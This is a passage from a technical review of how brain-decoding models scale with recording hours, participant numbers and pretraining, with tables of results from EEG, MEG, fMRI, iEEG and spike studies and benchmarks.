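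Under the rule for text of 20 tokens per parameter, 150 billion tokens would be enough for a model with 7.5 billion parameters. OmniMouse levelled off at about one-hundredth of that size, with roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. CortexMAE levelled off at about 18 patches per parameter, which happens to be close to the rule for text. The ratios probably differ because an OmniMouse token is one measurement of one neuron, while a CortexMAE patch combines up to 1,024 values. Neither result supports a fixed ratio for all brain models.

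### Hours, people and variety

OmniMouse's token count also makes its dataset look larger than it is. Each neuron contributes about 65,000 measurements on average, at 6–14 per second, so a typical session lasts between one and three hours. The 323 sessions total perhaps 400–1,000 hours, recorded from mice watching images and films with their heads held still. Willeke and colleagues conclude that further progress will need richer tasks and more varied images as well as larger recordings.

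Chen and colleagues suspect a similar problem in iBrain's data. Recordings from the same person or session contain much of the same information, so the variety in a collection may grow more slowly than its hours. This would explain why iBrain's gains shrank after 2,000 hours, but the researchers did not test the idea by changing the variety while keeping the hours fixed.

CortexMAE offers a limited test. Lane and colleagues compared all 2,058 hours of their Connectome data with the resting scans alone and the task scans alone:

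| Pretraining data | Hours | Identifying objects | Identifying tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scans | 2,058 | 31.0% | 98.9% |
| Rest only | 1,072 | 30.8% | 97.5% |
| Tasks and films only | 987 | 28.7% | 98.5% |

Removing the task scans halved the data but barely changed performance at identifying objects. Removing the resting scans lowered performance by 2.3 percentage points, even though it left about the same amount of data. The kind of recording can matter more than the number of hours, and the better kind depends on the task.

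The effect of adding people is harder to isolate, because most of these studies add people and hours together. CortexMAE's smallest and largest training sets both contain about two hours per person. Ye and colleagues also included all of a person's recordings whenever they added that person. These results show that larger datasets help, but not whether an hour from a new person helps more than another hour from the same person.

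Han and colleagues varied the number of patients while holding the total amount of data fixed. Decoding scores showed no steady trend between 2 and 16 patients. Han and colleagues suggest that the best results require balancing the number of patients against the amount of data from each. Chance is an equally plausible explanation, because electrode positions vary so much between patients that the score of a model trained on two or four depends heavily on which patients they are. The full collection averages about 140 hours per patient but has only 37 patients, too few to settle how much diversity helps.

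## Is it better to record more people or more hours per person?

It depends on who the model is for. Recording more hours per person helps most when the model will decode detailed content, such as words or pictures, from someone it was trained on. Recording more people helps most when the model will predict a trait or diagnosis for people it wasn't trained on. Some tasks, such as sleep staging, benefit from both.

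Most pretraining studies increase the number of people and the hours of recording at the same time, so their results cannot show which helps more. Better evidence comes from supervised studies, in which researchers train a model on labelled recordings and vary the amount of data.

### Decoding pictures and words

*Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues, 2025) compares eight public datasets in which 84 people looked at pictures for a total of 498 hours. A computer-vision model converts each picture into 1,536 numbers that describe its content. A decoder predicts those numbers from the brain's response to a single showing of the picture. Its score is the correlation between the predicted and true numbers.

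Each doubling of recording time raised the score by about the same amount. The score did not plateau for any recording method.

| Method | Responses needed for a correlation of 0.01 | Gain per doubling of hours (EEG = 1) | Estimated cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | 4,900–5,000 | 1.0 | $263 |
| MEG | 2,300 | 1.4 | $550 |
| fMRI, 3 tesla | 123–522 | 1.1 | $935 |
| fMRI, 7 tesla | 57 | 1.7 | $1,093 |

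In the third column, only 7-tesla fMRI's lead over EEG is well outside the margins of error. EEG needs almost 90 times as many responses as 7-tesla fMRI to reach the same low score, but it collects them much faster. One EEG experiment showed a new picture every 0.1 seconds, compared with every 10 seconds in one fMRI experiment.

Adding people helped much less. In the largest dataset, an EEG study, going from 24 participants to all 48 raised the correlation by 0.004, which is within the range of chance. In two of the fMRI datasets, the score fell as people were added.

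This result counts less against recording more people than it first appears to. Banville and colleagues tested each model on the same people it had trained on, so they measured whether other people's recordings help someone who already has data of their own. All 48 participants in the EEG study also saw the same set of about 22,000 pictures, so an extra person added no new pictures, while extra hours from the same person did. The recordings were also noisy. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) used the same dataset but kept only 10 participants because the signal from the others was too weak.

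Gokce and colleagues studied the reverse problem, predicting the brain's response from the picture. For each of more than 600 vision models, they fitted a linear formula per person that converts the model's internal activity into that person's recorded responses. The predictions improved roughly with the logarithm of the number of picture-response pairs. Adding pairs helped more than using a better-trained vision model.

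They also trained a vision model further on the recordings themselves. fMRI data improved the predictions most, followed by MEG data, while the noisy EEG dataset made them slightly worse. The gains were all small, and for one standard model the average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535.

One result favours pooling data across people. A more flexible formula that shares most of its parameters across participants, with a small separate part for each, beat the same design fitted to one person at a time on all six datasets compared. Its average score was 0.527, against 0.503. However, for MEG and one of the EEG datasets, a plain linear formula for each person did best.

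Evidence from language decoding also suggests, though less firmly, that it is better to record more hours per person. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on nine EEG and MEG datasets, with 723 people reading or listening to sentences. They counted a prediction as correct if the right word was among the decoder's top 10 choices out of 250, so guessing would score 4%. Accuracy reached 37% on the best dataset. It had no consistent relationship with a dataset's total hours, but showed a weak upward trend with hours per person.

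They conclude that a laboratory with a fixed recording budget should record a few people for many sessions each. But the trend comes from nine datasets that also differ in language, equipment and task. Within the datasets, adding people did raise accuracy, again roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data and with no clear plateau. The 2024 preprint, *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants*, included the advice to record more data per person in its abstract. The published version keeps this advice only in the results and adds a warning that data from a few individuals may not help decode language from new people.

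The largest gain from recording more hours per person comes from a study of one healthy man in Japan. In *Scaling Law in Neural Data*, Sato, Tomeoka and colleagues (2024) recorded his EEG for 175 hours over 48 days while he read novels and game dialogue aloud. Their decoder receives five seconds of EEG and picks the matching five seconds of speech from 512 candidates. Trained on the full training set, it was right 48% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. With about 10 hours, which is typical for this kind of work, it was right only 2.5% of the time. Accuracy was still rising at the largest amount of data.

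The training data came from the first 80% of the recordings and the test data from the last 10%, so the decoder had to cope with changes in the signal from day to day.

However, reading aloud moves the face, and a decoder could use muscle signals in the EEG to work out what a person is saying. Sato and colleagues recorded muscles around the mouth and left eye, subtracted the part of the EEG they could predict from these signals, and trained the decoder to ignore artificially added muscle activity. They did not record muscles in the jaw, tongue or throat, so some muscle signals may remain in the EEG. A paralysed user would produce little of this activity, so they might benefit much less from 175 hours of recording. The study had only one participant, so it shows that recording more hours per person helps, but not whether it helps more than recording more people.

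### Predicting diagnoses and traits

A diagnostic model is useful only if it works on patients it has never seen. Bomatter and Gouk (2025), in *Is Limited Participant Diversity Impeding EEG-based Machine Learning?*, explain why this makes the number of people so important. Researchers usually cut each recording into short segments, so a dataset has n people with m segments each. Segments from the same person resemble one another, and the model can learn that person's peculiarities instead of the general pattern. Statistical theory describes how quickly this overfitting shrinks, measured as the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new people:

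gap ∝ 1/√n + 1/√(mn)

Recording more people shrinks both terms, while recording more segments per person shrinks only the second. Once m, the number of segments per person, is large, the first term dominates, and recording the same people for longer barely helps. If people differ very little for the task, or the model can ignore their differences, the second term matters more and extra segments are worth recording.

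Bomatter and Gouk tested this on three tasks, each with a dataset of more than 1,000 people:

- **Abnormal EEG:** when they trained a small convolutional network to tell normal recordings from abnormal ones, more segments per person brought no substantial improvement. More people helped a great deal, even when the total number of segments stayed the same.
- **Dementia:** the pattern was similar.
- **Sleep staging:** both kinds of data helped. With the most segments available per person, 25 people were enough to match 400 people with five half-minute segments each.

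Accuracy on all three tasks rose strongly as the number of people grew from 25 to several hundred, then flattened. Bomatter and Gouk estimate that, at the top of the range, doubling a dataset by recruiting another 1,600 people would add about one percentage point. Few EEG studies record that many people. In a 2019 review of 154 studies that Bomatter and Gouk cite, half of the datasets had fewer than 13 people and only six had more than 250.

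The same study also compared LaBraM, the early EEG foundation model, with and without pretraining. On abnormal EEG, the pretrained version needed only 10–20 segments per person to match the version without pretraining at 320. Pretraining therefore had mostly the same effect as recording more hours per person, although it also helped when there were few people.

The usual advice for fMRI has been to recruit as many people as possible. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) argued for this approach in studies that link brain scans to traits such as cognitive ability. *Balancing sample size and scan duration in functional MRI studies*, a later commentary, reports that they put the minimum at about 2,000 people for a realistic correlation of 0.1.

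Ooi and colleagues found that longer scans can partly make up for having fewer people. They predicted 76 traits and other measures from nine fMRI datasets, using the strength of the connections between 419 brain regions. For scans of up to 20 minutes, accuracy depended almost entirely on total scan time (the number of people multiplied by the minutes per person), so doubling either one gave about the same benefit.

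Beyond 20–30 minutes of scanning per person, adding people improved predictions more than lengthening the scans. In the Human Connectome Project, 200 people with 14-minute scans gave a correlation of 0.33 between predicted and actual cognitive scores. Using 3.5 times as many people raised it to 0.45, while making the scans 4.1 times as long raised it only to 0.40.

Ooi and colleagues explain this with a formula much like the one for EEG. With N people and T minutes each, one part of the uncertainty in a prediction shrinks as 1/N and another as 1/(NT). The 1/N part comes from estimating the group average, which longer scans cannot improve. The 1/(NT) part comes from estimating how an individual departs from that average, which requires a reliable scan. When scans are short, the 1/(NT) part is large, so extra minutes help a lot.

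Longer scans look even better when the budget is in dollars, because recruiting and screening each participant has a fixed cost. On average, 30-minute scans were the most cost-effective and saved 22% compared with 10-minute scans. Scanning for somewhat too long wasted less money than stopping too early. The best length was shorter when participants did a task in the scanner and longer for predictions based on structures deep in the brain.

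Mauricio and colleagues tried to put the trade-off for EEG into a scaling law with separate terms for people and trials, where a trial is one labelled stretch of signal:

L = A/t^α + B/s^β + L∞

L is the model's loss on new people, L∞ is the loss floor, t is the number of trials per person and s is the number of people. Both t and s are divided by their medians in the experiment. The law was fitted to five model designs on four datasets. The ranges below show how much the exponents vary across the five designs, and the last column gives the point after which more data added little.

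| Task and dataset | Exponent for trials (α) | Exponent for people (β) | Gains fade after about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined movement, PhysioNet | 0.07–0.49 | 0.08–0.87 | 65 people, 2 minutes each |
| Sleep stages, ISRUC | 0.06–2.47 | 0.07–0.91 | 35 people, 2–3 hours each |
| Abnormal EEG, Temple | 0.43–0.92 | 0.34–1.99 | 930 people, 1 minute each |
| Abnormal EEG, NMT | 0–0.99 | 0.07–0.32 | 970 people, 4 minutes each |

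The law predicts loss well for training sets modestly larger than those used to fit it. Mauricio and colleagues fitted it using at most half of the people in each training set, then used it to predict the loss with 75% and 100% of them. The typical error was below 0.1 in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

The exponents are much less trustworthy. The same recordings give very different exponents depending on the model, so the exponents do not measure a fixed property of EEG. In 11 of the 20 fits, L∞ is zero, which would mean that enough data could eliminate every error, an implausible result for a signal this noisy. A developer could reasonably use such a fit to predict the effect of doubling a dataset, but not of making it 100 times larger.

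The points where gains fade are relative to the best result within each dataset, and the Temple dataset had only 2.4 minutes of usable signal per person. These figures do not show that one minute is enough for every diagnosis, because a brief recording would usually miss a rare event such as a seizure.

In a separate test with one model, Mauricio and colleagues varied the number of people and the number of trials per person while keeping the total amount of data roughly constant. The results depended much more on the total than on how it was divided. The only clear exception was imagined movement with very little data, where five people with 72 trials each gave worse results than 12 people with 30 trials each. But each condition was repeated only five times, so the test could have missed moderate differences. In the two abnormal-EEG datasets, even the smallest groups had 100 and 15 people.

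They nevertheless advise laboratories to prioritize recording more people, arguing that a short recording from each is enough once there are many.

### Why the results differ

Studies disagree mostly because their tasks differ in whether the model must work on new people and whether the label changes during a recording.

| Task | Tested on | Label changes during a recording? | What helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
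| Pictures, words and speech | People in the training data | Yes | Hours per person |
| Sleep stages | New people | Yes | Both |
| Abnormal EEG, dementia, cognitive ability | New people | No | Number of people |

A patient with dementia has dementia in every segment of the recording, so a thousand segments from that patient are still only one example of the disease, mixed with everything else that is distinctive about the patient's brain. But a night of sleep contains many examples of each stage, and an hour of listening contains thousands of different words. When a model has to learn sleep stages or words, more hours from one person give it new examples.

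The neural patterns that encode fine content also vary more from brain to brain. The pattern that distinguishes two words depends on the folds of a person's cortex and the position of the sensors, whereas the slow waves of deep sleep look similar in most people. To learn one person's patterns, a decoder needs that person's data or a model that has learned to map one person's recordings onto another's.

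None of the picture and word studies above tested a decoder on people outside its training data, which is partly why their results favor more hours per person. A study that tested word decoding on new people might well find that the number of people matters more.

The public archives best suit the third row of the table. The Polish clinical collection, with short recordings from tens of thousands of people, is close to what these studies recommend for diagnosis. Datasets with many hours per person are much rarer. The original *LibriBrain* (2025) was about five times larger than the next comparable MEG dataset of a single listener, and the first decoders trained on it were still improving substantially as the training data grew.

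### How to split 100 hours

A laboratory that can record 100 hours of EEG could record one person for all 100 hours, 600 people for 10 minutes each, or something in between.

Results from Sato and colleagues allow a rough estimate for speech decoders. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of recording hours, a decoder trained on 100 hours from one person would reach about 40% accuracy. With 10 hours from each of ten people, and a separate decoder trained on each person's data alone, each decoder would reach about 2.5%.

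For a model that must work on people it wasn't trained on, we can use Bomatter and Gouk's formula to compare ways of splitting 100 hours of recording among different numbers of people. With 10-second segments, 100 hours make 36,000 segments, so the second term is 1/√36,000, or about 0.005, for every split, and only the first term changes. The formula leaves out constants, so let c be the weight of the first term, which is large when people differ a lot and small when they are similar.

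| Split | Speech decoder for a recorded person | Gap for strangers, c = 1 | Gap for strangers, c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person × 100 hours | About 40% | 1.005 | 0.015 |
| 10 people × 10 hours | About 2.5% | 0.32 | 0.008 |
| 100 people × 1 hour | Below 2.5% | 0.11 | 0.006 |
| 600 people × 10 minutes | Below 2.5% | 0.046 | 0.006 |

The values of c are illustrative, and the gaps are meaningful only relative to others in the same column. Going from 100 people to 600 cuts the gap by more than half when people differ a lot, as in diagnosis, but by only about 10% when they are much alike. In the latter case, a laboratory might prefer to record 100 people because it is simpler.

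Ooi and colleagues ran almost the same comparison with fMRI. They also kept the total at 100 hours, and predicted cognitive ability from splits ranging from 600 people with 10 minutes each to 100 people with an hour each. Accuracy was highest with 600 people and didn't fall significantly until the scans reached 50 minutes per person.

The two ends of that range cost very different amounts. At the lowest prices that Ooi and colleagues assume, $500 per hour of scanning and $500 in overheads per participant, scanning 600 people for ten minutes each would cost $350,000, while scanning 100 people for an hour each would cost $100,000. Both would produce 100 hours of data. For $350,000, a study could instead scan about 467 people for half an hour each and collect 233 hours.

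A laboratory can also combine the two approaches. *LibriBrain100* (Mantegna, Jayalath and colleagues, 2026) combines 80 hours of MEG from one person with about 44 minutes from each of 32 others. Everyone listened to Sherlock Holmes audiobooks, and the main participant also heard podcasts and specially designed sentences. The researchers took a model pretrained on about 300 hours of recordings from 800 people and trained it to recognise 50 common words. They counted a prediction as correct if the right word was among the model's top 10, so random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

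Adding the main participant's recordings to the training data raised accuracy for the other 32 people by about 15 percentage points, a consistent gain across all of them. Adding the 32 people's recordings helped the main participant less. Decoding improved on the podcasts and sentences but got slightly worse on the audiobooks, which make up most of that person's data.

Deep recordings from one person can therefore help others, as long as each of them contributes some data too. But Mantegna and colleagues compared training with and without those 80 hours, so the gain could come from having far more data. To find out whether depth itself helped, they would need to compare the 80 hours from one person with 80 hours spread across about a hundred additional people who heard the same range of material.

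## Does a pooled model work on people it has never seen?

A pooled model usually works on a new person, but only after calibration with some of that person's own data. With a few minutes to an hour or two of such data, pretraining on other people often improves decoding a great deal. The advantage shrinks as the person's own data grows, and in one large study it was gone after 1.5 hours of data. Without calibration, current models can detect fairly well whether a new person is hearing speech, but they do little better than chance on most other decoding tasks.

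### Degrees of transfer

A recording can be new to a model because it comes from a new session with a person in the training data, a new person, a new site or device, or a new task. A model that works after one of these changes can fail after another. *RPNT* (2026), which introduces a pretrained model for decoding movement from spikes, therefore tests new sessions, subjects, recording sites and types of behaviour separately.

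Tests also differ in how much calibration they allow. A zero-shot test allows none. Easier tests give the model some unlabelled recordings from the new person, or a few labelled examples for fitting a small part of the model, such as a linear probe. In the easiest tests, researchers fine-tune the whole model on the new person's labelled data. Researchers describe all of these as generalisation to new subjects, although only a zero-shot test shows whether the model works without any calibration effort from the user.

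With implanted arrays, even a new session with the same person is difficult. Le, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *SPINT*, compared decoders on three sets of spike recordings, from two monkeys and one person, each spread over several days. Their own model, SPINT, infers each neuron's role from a few unlabelled trials and leaves its parameters unchanged. NDT2 is an earlier pretrained model. The scores are R² for the movement or muscle activity that each decoder predicts:

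| Calibration on the new day | Decoder | Monkey, grasping | Monkey, fingers | Person, robotic arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Linear filter | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| None | Recurrent network | −0.60 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| A few unlabelled trials | SPINT | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| A few labelled trials | NDT2 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Full training data | NDT2 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

A negative score means the decoder predicted worse than always guessing the average. The recurrent network reached 0.75 on the grasping task when it could train on the new days' data, so its drop to −0.60 came from the change of day. The two uncalibrated decoders had trained on only one earlier session, which makes the comparison somewhat harsh. But Le and colleagues point out that a decoder robust enough to work without calibration would need months of labelled data from the user.

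### Why a new brain needs calibration

Within one person, electrodes shift, the surrounding tissue changes and neurons alter their behaviour. In a new person, the array records a different set of neurons.

*A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two noisy neurons, one that fires when the arm moves left and one that fires when it moves right. A model pretrained on any number of other brains might learn that such neurons are common, but not which of these two is which. To learn that, it would need examples from the new brain, and more than one or two because the neurons are noisy.

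They then tested how much this matters for their own model, NDT3, which has up to 350 million parameters and was pretrained on about 2,000 hours of spikes and movement from more than 30 monkeys and people. For one test, they gave the model a minute of data from a monkey's test session and added recordings either from the same monkey's other sessions or from a different monkey doing the same task. The same monkey's sessions helped a great deal, even when the model had been pretrained. The other monkey's sessions helped only models that had not been pretrained.

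Scrambling the order of the recording channels, so that the monkey's other sessions no longer matched the test session, made the monkey's own data about as unhelpful as another monkey's. Moving every channel by 16 places had the same effect. Much of the value of a user's own recordings therefore comes from knowing which channel is which, and a new person's channels start out mismatched in the same way.

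Part of the weakness is specific to NDT3, which reads channels in fixed groups of 32. SPINT does not depend on channel order, and neither does POYO, the spike model that learns a vector for each neuron. Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues leave open whether better methods could remove the limit. The problem is milder for EEG and MEG, whose sensors have known positions.

### How a test can flatter a model

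Even when researchers split the labelled recordings by person, a model may have pretrained on hours of unlabelled recordings from someone who later appears in the test set as a "new" subject.

Oganesian, Hashemi and Shanechi (2025), in *BaRISTA*, measured what this is worth. The tests used BrainTreebank, the iEEG recordings of patients watching films. For each test patient, they pretrained one version that included the patient's other sessions and one that left the patient out entirely. They then fine-tuned both on labelled data from the patient's test session. A score of 0.5 means guessing:

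| Pretraining | Sentence onset | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.683 | 0.627 |
| Other patients only | 0.841 | 0.852 |
| Other patients and the test patient | 0.862 | 0.869 |

About 90% of the gain from pretraining remained when the patient was absent. Unlabelled data from the test person therefore inflates the result, but only slightly. (Han and colleagues measured a much lower speech score for BaRISTA in their own comparison, so these figures are best compared only with one another.)

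A second risk is that brain signals drift slowly, so neighbouring segments resemble each other whatever the person is doing. In their main test, Oganesian and colleagues randomly assigned three-second segments to training, validation and test sets, which placed many test segments next to training segments. They repeated the work with the sets in chronological order and reached the same conclusions.

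If everyone in a dataset hears the same story, a decoder can also learn features of a particular passage from one listener and use them to decode another's recordings. *MEG-XL* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026), a study of word decoding from MEG, avoided this by assigning each passage to the same split (training, validation or testing) for all listeners.

### MEG and fMRI: large gains from little data

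*The Brain's Bitter Lesson* (Jayalath, Landau and colleagues, 2025) pooled nearly 400 hours of MEG from 900 people and reported improvements of 15–27% over the best earlier models, as well as transfer to new people, datasets and tasks. Its model processes half a second of signal at a time, which suits simple tasks such as detecting speech, but it did much less well at recognising words. When labelled data was scarce in the MEG-XL tests described below, it scored 22% on two of the three datasets and 32% on the third, compared with 20% for guessing.

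MEG-XL, the newer model, has 20 million parameters and reads two and a half minutes of signal at a time. Jayalath and Parker Jones pretrained it on about 300 hours of MEG by hiding three-second blocks across all sensors, 40% of the signal in total. They then fine-tuned the whole model on three other datasets of people listening to stories, where the task was to rank the correct word in the top 10 of 50 candidates.

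The table shows accuracy with 13% of the labelled training data and with all of it. The times are estimates based on the length of each dataset. LaBraM, the early EEG model, was the second-best pretrained model in all three low-data tests.

| Dataset | Labelled time per person at 13% | LaBraM at 13% | MEG-XL at 13% | MEG-XL with all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG-MASC, 27 people | 12 minutes | 33% | 47% | 46% |
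| Armeni, 3 people | 1 hour | 26% | 55% | 61% |
| LibriBrain, 1 person | 5.4 hours | 40% | 57% | 63% |

The MEG-XL paper also compares its model with the supervised word decoder by d'Ascoli and colleagues, which has about ten times as many parameters and no pretraining. According to the abstract, MEG-XL matched that decoder's accuracy with, for example, one hour of data instead of 50. These figures must be totals for a whole dataset, and MEG-MASC is the only dataset that fits them. Each of its 27 people would then have contributed about two minutes of data instead of nearly two hours.

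The comparison came out differently for people with more data. On the Armeni dataset, MEG-XL led the supervised decoder by about 10 percentage points until each person had around five hours of training data. On LibriBrain, the two models performed equally well up to 2.5 hours, after which the supervised decoder did better. MEG-XL beat a copy without pretraining throughout, so pretraining still helped MEG-XL even where the supervised decoder, which has a different design, outperformed it.

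Pretraining on longer stretches of signal, up to about 100 seconds, made the features more useful for decoding words. It also helped the model fill in a hidden three-second gap in recordings from unfamiliar people without calibration. Nobody has shown that words can be decoded from unfamiliar people without calibration. All the participants were listening, whereas a paralysed user would need a system that decodes attempted or imagined speech.

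An earlier fMRI model, MindEye2 (2024), reconstructs the photographs a person is looking at. Its developers pretrained it on seven of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, then adapted it to the eighth using one hour of that person's scans, out of the up to 40 hours per person in the dataset. Each person has a separate linear layer that feeds a shared model, so that hour must also be used to train the new person's layer.

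### Intracranial EEG: 164 trials instead of 3,500

BaRISTA and MEG-XL both need labelled data from the new person. In *Pretraining for Sample-Efficient Neural Interfaces*, Tang, Spalding and Cogan (2026) tried the harder task of using one patient's labels to decode another patient's recordings. Their model, MAPA, learns by reconstructing hidden parts of the signal. It receives each electrode contact's brain region and relative position along its probe. They pretrained it on 28 hours of BrainTreebank recordings from seven patients.

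They then froze MAPA and fitted a linear probe for each of 15 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether the patient is hearing speech or whether a word is long. The baseline is the same probe applied directly to the frequency content of the signal. Scores are averages over the 15 tasks:

| Source of the labelled trials | Baseline | MAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Same session | 0.674 | 0.695 |
| Another session with the same patient | 0.666 | 0.691 |
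| Another patient | 0.587 | 0.608 |
| Another patient, with the test patient also absent from pretraining | 0.558 | 0.570 |

Moving to another session barely lowered the average score, partly because the probe had twice as many labelled trials. Moving to another patient removed nearly half of the average score's margin above chance. Scores also varied widely between tasks. With labels from another patient, MAPA scored 0.815 for sentence onset and 0.779 for speech, but below 0.6 on 10 of the 15 tasks.

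The much larger figure in the abstract is a 21-fold saving in labels. With 164 labelled trials from the other patient, MAPA matched the score that the baseline reached with 3,500. The saving is an average over five test patients, with a 95% interval from 8 to 64. Three of the five had contributed recordings to pretraining. For the two who had not, the savings were 16-fold and 21-fold. For one of the other three, MAPA never reached the baseline's score, however many labels it had.

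Extra trials from someone else improve the baseline so little that its score barely rises between a few hundred trials and 3,500. A model that leads by only 0.02 can therefore match the baseline with thousands fewer labeled trials. Trials from the patient's own session are more informative, and with those the same lead reduced the number needed by a factor of only 2.8.

This decoding also uses some data from the new patient. Tang and colleagues used labelled trials from the first half of each test session to choose one setting of the probe, and the count of 164 excludes those trials. They did the same for the baseline, so the comparison is fair, but a hospital would still have to collect some labels.

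### Spikes: a benefit that fades quickly

The most direct evidence on when other subjects' data stops helping comes from models of spikes. Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues fine-tuned NDT3 on different amounts of data from eight movement datasets, four from monkeys and four from people. Pretraining improved the average result, but with 1.5 hours of training data from a dataset, models with and without pretraining did equally well. Adding more of the subject's own data still helped after that point, so there was more to learn from the recordings.

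The benefit also varied by task. More pretraining data helped a person attempting to control two cursors, regardless of the amount of calibration data, but the model without pretraining was competitive throughout for a monkey reaching to random targets. The test monkeys were all new to NDT3, but the test humans were new only to the versions pretrained on less than the full 2,000 hours, so the full model's results on people partly reflect how well it works on new sessions rather than new people.

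A separate experiment started with 1.5 hours of recordings from one test monkey and added 200 hours during pretraining. Decoding did not improve when the added hours came from more than ten other monkeys, but it improved slightly when they came from earlier experiments with the same monkey.

NDT3 also failed to generalise to new movements. After fine-tuning on three of the eight directions in which a monkey pushed, the model mostly predicted those three even when the monkey pushed in the other five. A simple linear decoder, fitted to a two-dimensional summary of the neural activity, got the new directions roughly right.

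Mentzelopoulos, Asmanis and colleagues (2025) report more optimistic results in *A Scalable, Causal, and Energy Efficient Framework for Neural Decoding*. Their low-power decoder, trained on 99 sessions from three monkeys, adapted to new animals and tasks from few examples. Azabou and colleagues likewise found that POYO gained a little on a fourth monkey after full fine-tuning. Both studies used much smaller collections of recordings than NDT3, and tasks that closely resemble one another.

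Mice allow a larger and more uniform test. *BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026) uses the International Brain Laboratory's recordings of 139 mice turning a wheel to move an image on a screen. Models can pretrain on 126 of the mice. For each session with the other 13, they calibrate on the first 40% of trials, roughly half an hour, and are tested on the last 40%. The comparison includes small, extensively tuned models trained on that session alone.

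The table shows five of the 11 models. POYO+ is a version of POYO that learns several tasks at once, and MtM learns by predicting hidden neural activity. The average rank covers eight behaviours, and lower is better.

| Model | Pretrained on other mice? | Licking (share explained) | Whisker movement (R²) | Left or right choice (accuracy) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POYO+ | Yes | 0.678 | 0.380 | 68.9% | 2.53 |
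| Convolutional network | No | 0.549 | 0.389 | 62.1% | 3.74 |
| MtM | Yes | 0.469 | 0.362 | 64.6% | 4.05 |
| POYO | No | 0.559 | 0.291 | 63.0% | 4.80 |
| Linear | No | 0.151 | 0.175 | 61.4% | 7.73 |

Pooling clearly helped the POYO design. But an ordinary convolutional network trained on half an hour of data from one mouse ranked above MtM, which had trained on 126 other mice. POYO+ had the advantage of pretraining on behavioural labels from all those mice. The results for predicting neural activity were also mixed. A pretrained model did best on each of the two tests, but MtM, which was best at filling in hidden neurons, was worse at forecasting than two of the models trained on a single session.

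One task in the benchmark worked without calibration. The best model used the activity of neurons in an unfamiliar mouse to identify which of ten broad brain regions they came from. It scored 0.65 out of 1, compared with 0.52 for a classifier that used only the timing between spikes. Firing patterns typical of a region seem to be common to all mice, so the model does not need to learn what each new neuron does. Andre and colleagues note that decoding behaviour with the pretrained models still requires calibration for every new session.

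### How many hours from others replace one from the user?

No study has measured a general exchange rate, but several report enough to estimate one roughly. For MAPA, the table counts each labelled trial as one second of signal and uses the tests that had labels from the patient's own sessions.

| Comparison | Pooled data | Labelled time saved per user |
|---|---|---|
| MEG-XL on MEG-MASC | 300 hours | About 1.8 hours |
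| MAPA, patient's own labels | 28 hours | 19–46 minutes |
| NDT3, new datasets | Up to 2,000 hours | At most about 1.5 hours |
| NDT3, monkey with 1.5 hours already | 200 hours from other monkeys | None |

For a single user, about 165 hours of other people's MEG replaced one hour of labelled recording. In the MAPA tests, replacing one hour took 36–89 hours of pooled iEEG, and this estimate is generous because four of the six patients were also in the pretraining data. Pooled recordings can be reused for each new user, so the total savings grow with the number of users. Across the 27 people in MEG-MASC, the same 300 hours of pooled MEG saved about 49 hours, or one hour for every six pooled. At the same saving per person, 170 users would save more hours than were pooled. Most of the pooled data also needed no labels, unlike the recordings it replaced.

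However, the time saved per user does not keep growing with the pool. NDT3 was pretrained on nearly seven times as much data as MEG-XL but saved each user no more time. The comparison is loose because the two models decode different things from different signals, but it is consistent with the two-neuron example. A model can learn what brain activity is generally like from other people's recordings, but the user must still provide data specific to their own brain.

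Pooling can also make a model worse. When Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues increased NDT3's pretraining data from 200 to 2,000 hours, the version with 45 million parameters became less accurate on the test monkey, while the larger version stayed about the same. MAPA fell below its baseline in all three kinds of test without information about where the contacts were. One version of BaRISTA, which received the coordinates of each contact and had to reconstruct whole lobes, scored 0.654 on sentence onset after pretraining and 0.688 without it. For both MAPA and BaRISTA, a better description of electrode location turned the loss into a gain on the same recordings.

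## Do large pretrained models beat small ones trained from scratch?

Large pretrained models usually outperform small ones trained from scratch, but mostly by small margins. In the broadest comparison of EEG models so far, pretrained models did better on most tasks than networks trained from scratch. In an earlier comparison, a network with about 2,000 parameters ranked second overall, and small models were clearly better when each user supplied only a few labelled examples. A shortage of data explains part of pretrained models' weak advantage, but repetitive recordings, noise and poorly chosen training objectives would have much the same effect.

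### What the benchmarks found

Five groups published large benchmarks in 2026. Three cover only scalp EEG: *EEG-FM-Compass*, NeuroAtlas (Kontras and colleagues), and EEG-Arena (from *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*). *NeuralBench* (Banville, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2026) adds a few MEG and fMRI tests, and *Brain4FMs* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes iEEG.

| Benchmark | Size | Pretrained models | Other models | How models adapt to a task |
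|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG-FM-Compass | 13 datasets | 12 | 8 | Full fine-tuning or linear probe |
| Brain4FMs | 21 datasets | 17 | 5, one for each kind of task | Mostly full fine-tuning |
| NeuralBench | 36 tasks, 94 datasets, 9,478 people, 13,603 hours | 6 | 8 | Full fine-tuning |
| NeuroAtlas | 42 datasets, about 260,000 hours | 13, of which 3 never trained on EEG | 7 | Linear probe |
| EEG-Arena | 57 tasks, 23 datasets | 30 | 25 | Mostly full fine-tuning |

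*EEG-FM-Compass* reports the result most often quoted against large models. CBraMod, with 4 million parameters, had the best average rank. EEGNet, a 2018 convolutional network with about 2,000 parameters, came second, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Models trained from scratch ranked first in 16 of 25 tests.

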